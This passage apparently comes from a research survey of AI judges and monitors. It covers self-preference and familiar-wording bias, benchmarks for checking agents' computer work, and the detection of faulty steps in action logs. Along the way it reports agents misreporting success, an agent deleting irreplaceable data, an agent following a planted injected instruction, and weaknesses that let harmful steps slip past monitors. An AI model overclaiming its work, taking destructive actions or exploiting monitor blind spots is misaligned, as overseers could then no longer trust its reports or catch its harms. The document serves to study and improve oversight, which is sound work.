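Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave each one after reading the text before it. In an invented example, a model reads the log entry "approved by Maria" and gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the log instead reads "approved by nobody" and the last word has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20.

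The same text can have low perplexity for one model and high perplexity for another. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own answers because the wording is familiar to them. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred a rival's. This 52-point gap was the largest among eight models, and three of the others tended to underrate themselves.

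Human votes control for quality only roughly in this comparison. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so some of the votes against it were probably close calls or mistakes, and a fair judge would often disagree with those votes.

Wataoka and colleagues then compared judges with people on pairs that had the same difference in perplexity. Four of the six open models they analysed favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether that answer was their own, which suggests they were responding to familiar wording rather than authorship. But the researchers couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, so this explanation remained untested for the model with the strongest self-preference.

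### Better controls for quality

A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this objection to earlier studies and addresses it by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' true quality.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores for the same purpose. Trained annotators rated 5,364 answers from nine models, and a regression estimated how much higher each judge scored its own answers than the human ratings predicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, at around 0.02, but they can still change a ranking because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0.

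Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that a measure of judges' bias can mislead if it doesn't account for the quality of the answers. They had judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from the same four families, though no judge graded its own text. Qwen looks heavily biased if bias is measured by how much more often a judge chose its own family's answers than other families' answers. The gap was 16 points for Qwen, while Yi looks fair. But Qwen gave the best answers and Yi the worst. When Awuni and colleagues instead tested whether each family's answers did better with that family's judge than with the other three, all four families showed a bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Controlling for human ratings on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the effect.

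Awuni and colleagues also measured how familiar the wording was to the judge. On average, the judge gave each token about twice the probability in answers from its own family as in answers from others (a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4). When they added this measure to their regression, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the preference, but the regression can't show that it does, because models in a family may also share opinions about what makes a good answer.

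Answer order was a bigger problem than family. In 55.4% of pairs, the judges chose a different winner when the two answers were swapped. Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders, but a judge that sees each pair only once would also make these errors.

Two other studies from 2026 give familiarity a smaller role. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, judges graded answers against fixed criteria. If familiarity fully explained judges' preference for their own outputs, that preference should disappear among texts that are all highly predictable to the judge. The study's self-preference ratio is 1 for a fair judge. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, it was still 1.48 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

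The other study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and each judge's overall severity. But judges gave their own text an average of 5.16 when a label correctly named them as the author and 4.60 when it named another model, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The text was the same in both cases, so its perplexity can't explain the difference.

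The results may conflict partly because the studies used different tasks and models. Together, they make it likely that many judges modestly prefer familiar text, but they don't support the claim that perplexity accounts for all self-preference.

### Other languages and image captions

Translation can also change how familiar an answer is without changing its meaning. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The dataset identifies the right answer, so quality is easy to control for. The prompt told judges to ignore the language, but most still favoured English answers, at least when the question was also in English.

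The preferences of M-Prometheus-14B, a judge designed for many languages, had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, so perplexity can account for about 9% to 16% of the variation in them. The language of the answer explained some of the rest, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Perplexity may matter more than these figures suggest, because Zhou and colleagues had another model reword the answers before measuring their perplexity, and errors in the rewording would weaken the correlation.

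Judges of image captions show self-preference too. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models write captions for 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. To separate preference from quality, they adjusted for how generous each judge was and compared the judges' scores for the same model's captions. All 12 rated their own captions higher than the average judge did. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption describing a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture, while most of the other models scored it below their own averages.

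Koyama and colleagues suspect that familiar wording is the cause, but they didn't measure perplexity. Gemini may instead have misread the picture when it wrote the caption, then misread it the same way when it graded the caption. That would be worse for monitoring, because a monitor that makes the same mistake as the agent can't catch it, however the agent describes it.

Combining judges reduced the bias. A weighted combination of five models scored 0.15 on a measure of this bias, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. The combination agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did.

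### Models that rate their own actions

Most of these studies concern chat answers or captions. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested models as monitors of code and of actions taken with tools. A model rated an action either in the conversation where it had taken that action or in a fresh session where the user's message contained the same action.

In the fresh session, the ratings separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99%, compared with 92% when the model rated its code in a later turn of the same conversation and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single turn. The ratings rose mainly for broken code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed an attacker's planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk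 in a fresh session but 0 in the original conversation. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

The action was identical in both formats, so familiar wording alone can't explain the difference. Stating outright that the model had written the code had little effect, unlike the labels in the study of judges. But the bias was much weaker when the action in the conversation came from another model. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models somehow recognise their own work, and familiar wording may be part of how they do it.

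Developers can avoid much of this problem by having the monitor read each action in a fresh session. They should also test monitors on actions that the same model has just taken, because testing on stored actions from other models can make self-monitoring look safer than it is.

### What familiarity would do to a monitor

A monitor that prefers familiar text might raise false alarms about odd but harmless behaviour, such as an agent writing its notes in Yoruba or in a shorthand it developed over a long task. The Yoruba case is plausible because Zhou and colleagues found that judges marked down answers for their language even when told to ignore it. But the judges in that study chose between two answers, while a monitor usually decides whether a single log looks suspicious, so we can only infer that unfamiliar language would lead to more flags.

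Surprise is often useful to a monitor, which should notice an unlikely phrase like "approved by nobody". The bias toward familiar wording does harm when the monitor mistakes unusual wording for an unusual action, or overlooks an unusual action because the wording is ordinary.

Wrongdoing can look ordinary in a log because most of the text is routine. In an invented log of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 4, replacing one token of probability 0.25 with one of probability 0.001 raises the perplexity only to about 4.02. A monitor that judged the log by its overall familiarity would hardly detect the change, while one that looked at each step separately could. Even checking each step wouldn't help if every word was likely, as when an agent copies customer records to a "backup" folder that happens to be public. None of these studies measured whether familiar wording makes monitors miss such actions.

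There is more evidence about monitors from the same family as the agent. Awuni and colleagues measured both the greater familiarity and the preference in chat answers, and Khullar and colleagues measured how leniently models treat their own recent actions. Neither tested the common arrangement in which a separate monitor reads a long log by another model of the same family. The monitor would probably find the agent's writing familiar, but it is only an inference that it would therefore miss more wrongdoing. A monitor from another family might avoid the problem, but if it is much less capable, it could miss more wrongdoing overall.

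To test whether wording affects a monitor's verdicts, researchers could take logs of harmless and harmful runs, keep the actions the same, and have models from several families rewrite only the agent's notes and explanations. If a monitor flagged fewer harmful runs when a model from its own family wrote the notes, familiar wording would be causing it to miss harm. If it flagged more harmless runs when the notes came from another family, unfamiliar wording would be causing false alarms.

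## Recordings of computer work: did the agent do what was asked?

A judge that grades computer work has to find its evidence in a recording that may contain more than a hundred screenshots, while a judge that compares an answer with a short reference has all its evidence in a line or two. Most of the screenshots will look right. If the agent opened the correct programs, edited a file and exported it, the judge may conclude that the task is done without checking every detail of the request.

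In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) built the closest thing to a counterfactual image for whole recordings. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in an important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each one without AI tools. Lù and colleagues swapped the instructions within each pair, so that each recording showed competent work from start to finish, but for a slightly different request than the one now attached to it.

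The benchmark has 523 recordings with their own instruction and 850 with the other one. The median recording has 121 steps, each made up of a screenshot and an action such as a click. When a recording appears with both instructions, the two items form a matched pair that differs only in the instruction.

In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle in it. Over a recording of 115 steps in the graphics programs Inkscape and GIMP, the person draws a pentagon instead. They then recolour the shape and export the logo as instructed, so everything after the mistake looks correct. A judge catches the mistake only by comparing the shape on the screen with the one requested.

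The benchmark tests whether a judge expects a coherent piece of work to be the work the user wanted. This differs from expecting a dog to have four legs, because a pentagon in a logo isn't odd in the way a five-legged dog is. The swap also runs in both directions, so a judge with a general preference for triangles would score better on one item and worse on the other.

A second example has 195 steps and includes publishing unrequested changelog content (notes on what changed in a product). Claude Opus 4.7 passed it. It also passed a recording in which the person finished a project-management task and then posted to a channel read by the whole organisation. GPT-5.5 rejected that recording. In cases like these, the requested work has been done and the judge has to notice something extra, like the collapsed lung in a report about a nodule.

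### Lenient judges and strict ones

Lù and colleagues ran some judges "directly", with the whole recording in a single prompt, and gave others tools to open the screenshots and action log as they chose. The table shows results for 528 difficult items. The last column is the sensitivity measure *d′*, calculated here from the two percentages, assuming that suspicion scores for valid and mismatched work form two bell curves of equal width.

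| Judge | How it read the recording | Valid work accepted | Mismatches rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Directly | 56.4% | 80.7% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Directly | 93.8% | 61.5% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Directly | 95.2% | 43.9% | 1.5 |

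The two Qwen models approve most work that looks complete, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini reject a large share of valid work. GPT-5.5 with tools and Qwen 3.6 27B are about equally good at telling valid work from mismatches, but their thresholds for approving work are very different. The same is roughly true of Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. So a general tendency to assume success can't explain all the errors, though it may explain many of Qwen's.

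Strict judges also make mistakes. Opus 4.7 marked one recording as a failure because it concluded that a copy of some code was in a program's default folder instead of the folder named in the instruction. GPT-5.5 and the human reviewers considered the task done.

GPT-5.5 with tools has the highest average of the two percentages, 80.9%, but it wouldn't necessarily make the best monitor. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are mismatches. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would catch nine of them and reject about 280 valid runs, while Qwen 3.6 27B would catch six and reject about 60. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed mismatch is and how many rejected runs people can check.

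These rates would be too pessimistic for ordinary work, because Lù and colleagues selected the difficult items using the errors of three other models. Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, Inkling and Kimi K2.7 Code each judged every item eight times, and an item counted as difficult if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. On the remaining 683 items, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6% and Opus 4.7 averaged 94.6%. The selection may also lower the Qwen judges' scores, if they make the same mistakes as the Qwen model used to select the items. Lù and colleagues found that the ranking of judges hardly changed when they selected items using any one of the three models alone, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

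Tools helped GPT-5.5 but not Qwen 3.6 27B, which averaged 77.6% when it read the recording directly and 70.4% with tools. One possible reason is that judges with tools open few images. Opus 4.7 opened about eight per recording and GPT-5.5 about twelve, although both could also read the log of actions. A judge that never opens the screenshot with the pentagon can't compare it with the request, regardless of what it expects to see.

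Lù and colleagues also asked judges to name the type of mistake. A judge got credit for identifying a harmful side effect only if it rejected the recording and chose the label "bad side effect". GPT-5.5 did this for 24.1% of the harmful side effects, Opus 4.7 for 12.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 7.3%. These figures are low mostly because judges chose the wrong label, not because they passed the recordings. Gemini passed only about 31 of the 301 difficult mismatches, and 107 of those mismatches were side effects, so it must have rejected at least 76 of the side effects, usually under another label. A wrong label still matters to a reviewer, who may look for a wrong setting when the agent has in fact published something.

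The recordings come from people, so they leave out typical agent failures such as loops, crashes and gradual drift. Lù and colleagues didn't measure how often independent annotators agree on the labels. Reviewers discarded 327 of the 850 recordings with matching instructions because they couldn't resolve doubts about them. This suggests that even people find it hard to confirm that someone did a long task exactly as requested.

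### When the agent reports success

A recording of an agent usually contains the agent's own account of its work. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes these accounts as often optimistic. An agent may report that it clicked a button when the click missed, or that it filled in a spreadsheet cell when it edited the one beside it. A judge that relies on such a report will wrongly conclude that the step succeeded.

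*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that models from more than 13 families have a strong tendency to approve what agents did on websites, computers and robots. Extra computation during judging didn't remove this tendency. The paper proposes having the judge describe good behaviour from partial information about the task before it evaluates the recording. Like NOVA's normal descriptions, this turns an expectation into something to compare the recording with.

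AgentRewardBench, an earlier benchmark by Lù and others with 1,302 recordings of web agents, had similar results. For every judge tested, at least 30% of the runs that judge passed were failures according to the human labels. Those labels aren't perfect either. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 30 runs that the annotators had labelled successful and disputed eight of them. In one, the agent was asked to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. Stricter labels wouldn't improve the judges' record, though, because relabelling a success as a failure can't raise the share of passed runs that succeeded.

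Trust in the agent's account can't explain all of this, because the lenient judges in AgentHorizon had no such account. A researcher can isolate the effect of that trust by showing a judge the same run with and without the agent's words. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses a design of this kind, with one condition that removes everything the agent wrote and leaves only the user's requests and the output of the tools.

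Developers can also check an agent's account directly when they have a record of what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.8 an agent's final report and the facts about which files the agent had read. Opus 4.8 marks the report as overclaiming if the agent explicitly said it had read files in full, never touched at least one of them, and disclosed nothing that would excuse the gap. A report that only fails to mention the gap counts separately, as an omission. The standard is lenient because an agent counts as having touched a file if it saw just one line that appears only in that file.

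### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, built a judge that is supposed to resist both a plausible recording and a confident agent. They call it the Universal Verifier. It works in stages:

1. A language model writes a list of criteria from the user's request alone, before it sees the recording. Each criterion is worth a number of points.
2. The model scores the criteria from the text of the agent's actions, without any images.
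3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keeps the most relevant few for every criterion.
4. It writes down what those screenshots show and scores the criteria again. Where the agent's account and the screen disagree, the screen counts.
5. A separate pass searches for lasting changes that the user didn't ask for.
6. The model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

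The last stage sorts the failures by type and assigns each to a step. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, most of them in parallel.

The verifier gives two results. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available

The process score includes only the criteria that apply. In one task, the user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the price, for a total of 10/13, or 77%. If there had been no direct flight, the third criterion would not have applied, and the same work would have scored 9/9. The outcome is judged separately, as a yes or no. An agent blocked by a login page may have a perfect process score and still fail on outcome,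 because the user didn't get what they wanted.

Writing the criteria first keeps the recording from influencing them. In early versions, the model wrote and scored the criteria in a single call, and it tended to write criteria that fitted what the agent had done. In the logo example, a judge that has already seen the pentagon might write a criterion that requires only "a geometric accent". The expectation then comes from the recording, as it did in the patterned grids.

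The two rounds of scoring are meant to catch invented claims. If the scoring model sees the images from the start, it may use them to justify a statement for which the agent had no basis. A difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page the agent had visited gave 2.8%.

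The search for side effects resembles the open-ended second review in Shin's radiology tests, but it covers only lasting changes. In one task, the user asked the agent only to compare shipping costs, but it put the product in the shopping cart.

### Better design or a newer model?

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions. WebJudge receives the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up. The comparison used 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by annotators hired through the company Browserbase.

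Rosset and colleagues count a failed run that gets a pass as a false positive. For a monitor, the same error is a miss.

| Judge | Underlying model | Failed runs passed (in-house / Browserbase) | Successful runs rejected (in-house / Browserbase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
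| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The contrast between 45% and 1% overstates the design's effect, because the two judges used different models. Moving WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cut the share of failed in-house runs it passed from 45% to 10%. The Universal Verifier still passed 36% of failed runs when it ran on GPT-4o, and 15% on o4-mini. The newer model therefore reduced this kind of error more than the design did.

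The design helped more with overall agreement. On GPT-4o, Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.31 for WebVoyager and 0.53 for the Universal Verifier. Moving WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 raised its kappa only to 0.43, because the newer model also made it reject many more successful runs. Much of GPT-5.2's effect was to make the threshold stricter, and the staged procedure reduced the harm from that. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the design and not the model, which their figures support for kappa but not for the drop in false positives.

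The labels also favour the verifier somewhat. Its designer spent three weeks refining it against the in-house runs. The figures for the Browserbase runs use labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. Against the labels they gave before reading these, the verifier rejected 62% of the successful runs, and kappa was 0.39. Annotators then changed 34 of their outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure.

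Some of those changes were clearly right. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at a UPS location because they sounded like normal UPS services, then found that none of them appeared in any screenshot. The annotator described the mistake as "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge", which is answering from expectation, the same problem examined in the tests of models. But an annotator can also accept a detailed explanation that is wrong. A fairer test would include some false explanations and count how often annotators accepted them.

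### States that no screenshot shows

Some failures leave no trace in the recording. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* gives the example of an agent that types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before the file is saved. Because every frame looks correct, the judge's best guess may be that the file was saved, but it should report that as a guess.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids guessing by using code to read the state of the software. Each of its 1,000 tasks, across 33 desktop programs, comes with checks that open the saved file or query the program or its database. On 120 runs that people also graded, the checks matched the human verdict 113 times, and a language-model judge with the same criteria matched it 95 times. The judge picked the steps most likely to hold evidence, looked at their screenshots, and could request more.

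Wei and colleagues attribute the judge's errors partly to details that are tiny on the screen. For example, an agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks almost the same. Other errors involved terminal output that had scrolled out of view. A judge might miss the spreadsheet mistake because it expected two filled cells or because the difference was too small to see, and the comparison can't tell which.

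Checks written in code also make mistakes. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues found 76 cases in which the check, not the agent, was wrong, and they repaired 68 of them automatically. Before the repairs, the checks agreed with people on about 85% of the 120 graded runs, not far above the judge's 79%. The benchmark also leaves out 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check, for example because it couldn't tell whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. A judge that looks at the picture might do better on those tasks.

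### Making the judge gather evidence

Even when a recording contains the evidence, a judge may fail to use it. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions from live websites. One agent, asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout, replied that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition linked to stress. But the agent had reached only a list of search results on topics such as "Diabetes Burnout", which did not include that statement. The answer matched what the model already knew, so a judge with similar knowledge would also find it plausible.

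Nam and colleagues' judge first writes down the text and visual cues in each screenshot. It then matches these notes to the agent's claims and to a human-written list of what the agent needed to verify, before deciding whether the notes support the claims. The judge agreed with people on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on the length of the run. The same model agreed on 58% to 72% when it judged from the images without taking these notes.

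This large gain resembles the gain from making a model point to each leg before counting. Part of it may come from sharper input, because some comparison runs used shrunken images and others showed the judge only eight images at a time. The notes can also lose information. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the notes left out the relevant details, so the later steps couldn't use them.

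Agents look much less reliable by this stricter standard. An agent built on Gemini gave answers that seemed to complete the task in 83.2% of runs, but its own observations fully supported the answer in only 48.6%. In 12.7% of runs, the agent never saw the evidence it needed. Three annotators reviewed 27 runs that the judge had put in this group, and all three agreed with the judge on 25. The difference between 83.2% and 48.6% shows how often a judge that checks only whether an answer sounds right would approve one that the agent's observations don't fully support. Such an answer can still be true, so the difference isn't an error rate.

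Two systems, both called VeriCUA, also inspect the computer after the agent has finished. In one of them, *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026, from Google and the University of Hong Kong), the judge first looks at which programs, files and databases exist, then writes a list of requirements and chooses checks for each. Unlike the Universal Verifier, it inspects the computer before writing the list, so it has details such as where a program keeps its notes. Every essential requirement must follow from the user's request, so that what the judge finds doesn't change the task.

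The system labels evidence as "attested" or "asserted". A saved file or a screenshot taken after an action is attested. A screenshot taken before the action is only asserted, as is the agent's message that it has finished. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look next, but it can't establish that a requirement is met. The system marks a requirement as unmet only when separate checks refute it, and abstains when the evidence is inconclusive.

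The system passed 7.7% of failed runs on Android phones, 13.9% on desktop computers and 5.4% in scientific software. A judge that used the same model but saw only the final screenshot passed 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8%. Some of the improvement comes from abstaining, because the system left 18% to 30% of runs undecided and these count as failures. But it was right on 89% to 95% of the runs it did decide, and it rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. In one such case, the user had asked for one video and the agent had recorded three clips. The final screen showed no sign of the extra clips, but the phone's media store listed all three.

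On Android, the system reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could only look at the screen, and on 82% when it could also read stored files and databases. It passed three of 41 failed runs in both conditions.

The benefit is smaller when the judge has only a recording. On 284 difficult recordings, the system was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the same Gemini model in a single call. A stronger model can replace much of the procedure in this setting. In a single call, Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of the difficult recordings and 89.7% of the full set of 1,019, where the system was right on 87.2%. The system also used about 350,000 tokens per recording, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges together.

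### Learning what to check

In the other system named *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a judge is trained to decide what to check and when to stop. A second model, the probe, carries out the checks on the live computer. For a task that required notes on every slide of a presentation, the trained judge had the probe look for one slide without notes, which is enough to prove failure. GPT-5.4, given the same role without this training, had the probe compare every slide, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer.

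Untrained judges, including a model with 4 billion parameters and GPT-5.4, agreed with the benchmarks' own checks in 68% to 70% of cases on average. Training raised the small model's agreement to 74%. It tied with GPT-5.4 at about 82% on desktop tasks, the kind it had trained on. Its advantage over GPT-5.4 came from phone and web tasks that were new to it, which is better evidence of a general skill than a high score on familiar tasks.

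Checking with the probe also improved the trained judge's accuracy on desktop tasks, from 74.1% without the probe to 82.0% with up to two rounds of checks. Wang and colleagues also studied 33 runs in which the recording left out the decisive state but the probe could still reach it. The trained judge directed 61.9% of the probe's actions at relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4. For instance, to confirm that a presentation setting was off, the trained judge named the menu containing the setting, and the probe reached it in two steps, whereas a probe that wasn't given the menu's name stopped after nine steps without finding it.

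The way the judge was rewarded in training could cause trouble in a monitor. It received the highest reward for a correct verdict reached without any check, and the largest penalty, except for giving no verdict, for a wrong verdict reached without one. That makes sense when failures are common, but if only one run in 10,000 were bad, a judge could earn nearly the maximum reward by approving every run without checking. Developers who train a monitor this way would need to include many more bad runs than occur in practice, or penalise misses far more heavily.

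### Which of these errors come from expectation?

A judge can err because it lacks access to the evidence, as with an unsaved file, or because it misreads an image, as may happen with a crowded spreadsheet cell. Long recordings could also cause errors, but EVIDENT suggests that length is not the main cause. When Nam and colleagues gave the judge all the images at once, it agreed with people on 72% of runs with at most 17 steps, 64% of those with 18 to 34, and 68% of longer runs. Having the judge take notes first raised agreement by at least 17 points at every length, so without notes it was making poor use of even the short recordings.

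The cases that look most like the five-legged dog are those where the evidence is large, visible and relevant, such as the pentagon. In a control experiment in AgentHorizon, Qwen 3.6 27B judged recordings without seeing the instruction, and called about 99% of them successful whether or not they matched it. When it was given the instruction but only the final screenshot, it rejected most recordings, again whether or not they matched. Its tendency to report success therefore isn't fixed, and seems to depend on seeing a complete piece of work.

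AgentHorizon's judges return a verdict and a sentence or two of explanation, which is too little to tell whether a judge that passes the pentagon has seen it. A researcher could test this in the same way as for the blank approval field, by asking the judge what shape is on the canvas at step 38, once under each of the two instructions.

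## Action logs: finding the step that does not belong

An agent that works through a command line or other software tools leaves a text log, so its monitor doesn't have to interpret screenshots. But a harmful step can still look as reasonable as the steps around it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The project still passed its check, so the run counted as a success.

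### Altering one step of a correct run

To test whether models can find such steps, researchers need logs in which they know where the fault is. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made these from 34,436 successful runs covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and embodied AI, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. They altered one step in each run, usually in the middle, and had a language model write the rest so that it followed from the alteration. Because they had chosen the step, they knew where the anomaly began without anyone having to label it.

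A third of the anomalies are task failures, in which the agent reasons badly or calls the wrong tool. Another third are inefficiencies, such as a loop or a detour that doesn't change the result. In the rest, the agent carries on when it should stop. In some of these cases, Liu and colleagues removed a tool the task needed. In others, they inserted a message that the task was complete and had the agent ignore it.

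TrajBench pairs each of its 31,742 altered runs with the original, so half of its 63,484 runs are anomalous. People who checked 500 runs agreed with the label for the faulty step 94.5% of the time.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Right step, with matching error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
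| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B trained on TrajBench) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |

For the last column, a model had to give the number of the faulty step and reproduce the error in words that overlapped with the reference text. Liu and colleagues added the second requirement because models could score about 71.5% on the number alone, often without identifying what was wrong. But the comparison matches characters rather than meanings, and training teaches a model the expected wording as well as how to find errors. The rise from 5.5% to 53.8% may therefore overstate how much better the trained model is at finding them.

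### Do untrained models assume that actions are valid?

The untrained models' recall was lower than their precision, and Liu and colleagues conclude that such models "tend to assume agent actions are valid". If so, they are reporting what they expect, as a model does when it answers "four" for the number of legs on a five-legged dog.

The figures don't establish this. Taken at face value, they imply that Qwen3-4B flagged 69% of the anomalous runs and about 18% of the normal ones before training, and 82% and about 17% after. Training therefore made the model better at telling the two kinds apart. If its main problem had been a reluctance to flag anything, it should have raised few false alarms before training. Phi-3 Mini flagged about 28% of anomalous runs and 14% of normal ones, so it could barely distinguish them. All these models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and weak ability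 explains much of their low recall.

The paper also doesn't make clear what its figures measure. Phi-3 Mini's precision and recall should give an F1, averaged over the two classes, of about 54%, but the paper reports 30.65%. Precision and recall may themselves be averages over normal and anomalous runs. If so, flagging too many runs could produce the same gap between them as flagging too few, and the table wouldn't show which error the models made.

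Some of the misses may reflect different standards for what counts as an anomaly. In one example, an agent repeats a cleaning action and an untrained model does not flag it. The repetition is harmless, so the model may have detected it but classified it as normal, as the surveillance model may have done with the student on a bicycle.

A different test gave a very different result for the same kind of model. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) had GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into correct runs. Phi-3 Mini caught 82% of the altered runs with a precision of 80%. Two larger models, also old by now, did better: Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 98% and GPT-4o mini caught 97%. Some of the inserted steps are easy to spot, such as closing a music app in the middle of a request for music charts. But if these models always assumed that agents' actions are valid, they would have missed the easy cases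 too.

Expecting any particular step to be valid is also reasonable. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, only 3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong. If every step carried that risk, a run of 28 steps, their average length, would contain at least one mistake with this probability:

1 − 0.97²⁸ ≈ 57%

So a monitor that rightly expects each step to be fine can still be wrong to expect a whole run without mistakes. Most of these mistakes are ordinary errors, though, and the misconduct that monitors look for is much rarer. If one run in 100 were anomalous, the trained TrajAD model would raise about 20 false alarms for every anomaly it caught, at the rates in the table.

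### Frontier models and real failures

Several benchmarks use mistakes that agents made on their own. One of the best known, Who&When, asks a model to name the decisive mistake in a failed run. All 184 of its runs failed, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out, so the model knows there is a mistake to find. Models do badly even with this help. *FALAT* (2026) reports that the best model it tested without extra tools, Claude Sonnet 4, named the right step in 38.8% of runs by automatically generated agent systems and 18.9% of runs by hand-built ones. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of methods, including language-model judges, on 126 of the Who&When runs. The methods named the right step between 5% and 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing.

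Some of these errors may be disagreements about which mistake was decisive. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When run in which the agent recovered from the mistake labeled as decisive, then made another that it couldn't recover from. The paper's own benchmark has 170 failed runs, and the task is to find the first failure in each from which the agent never recovered.

Barke and colleagues also built a system that turns tool descriptions, company policies and earlier steps into rules, checks each step against them, and gives a judge a list of the violations. One rule counts the T-shirts in a tool's output and compares the total with what the agent told the customer. The system located the step more accurately than earlier methods, by an average of 75%.

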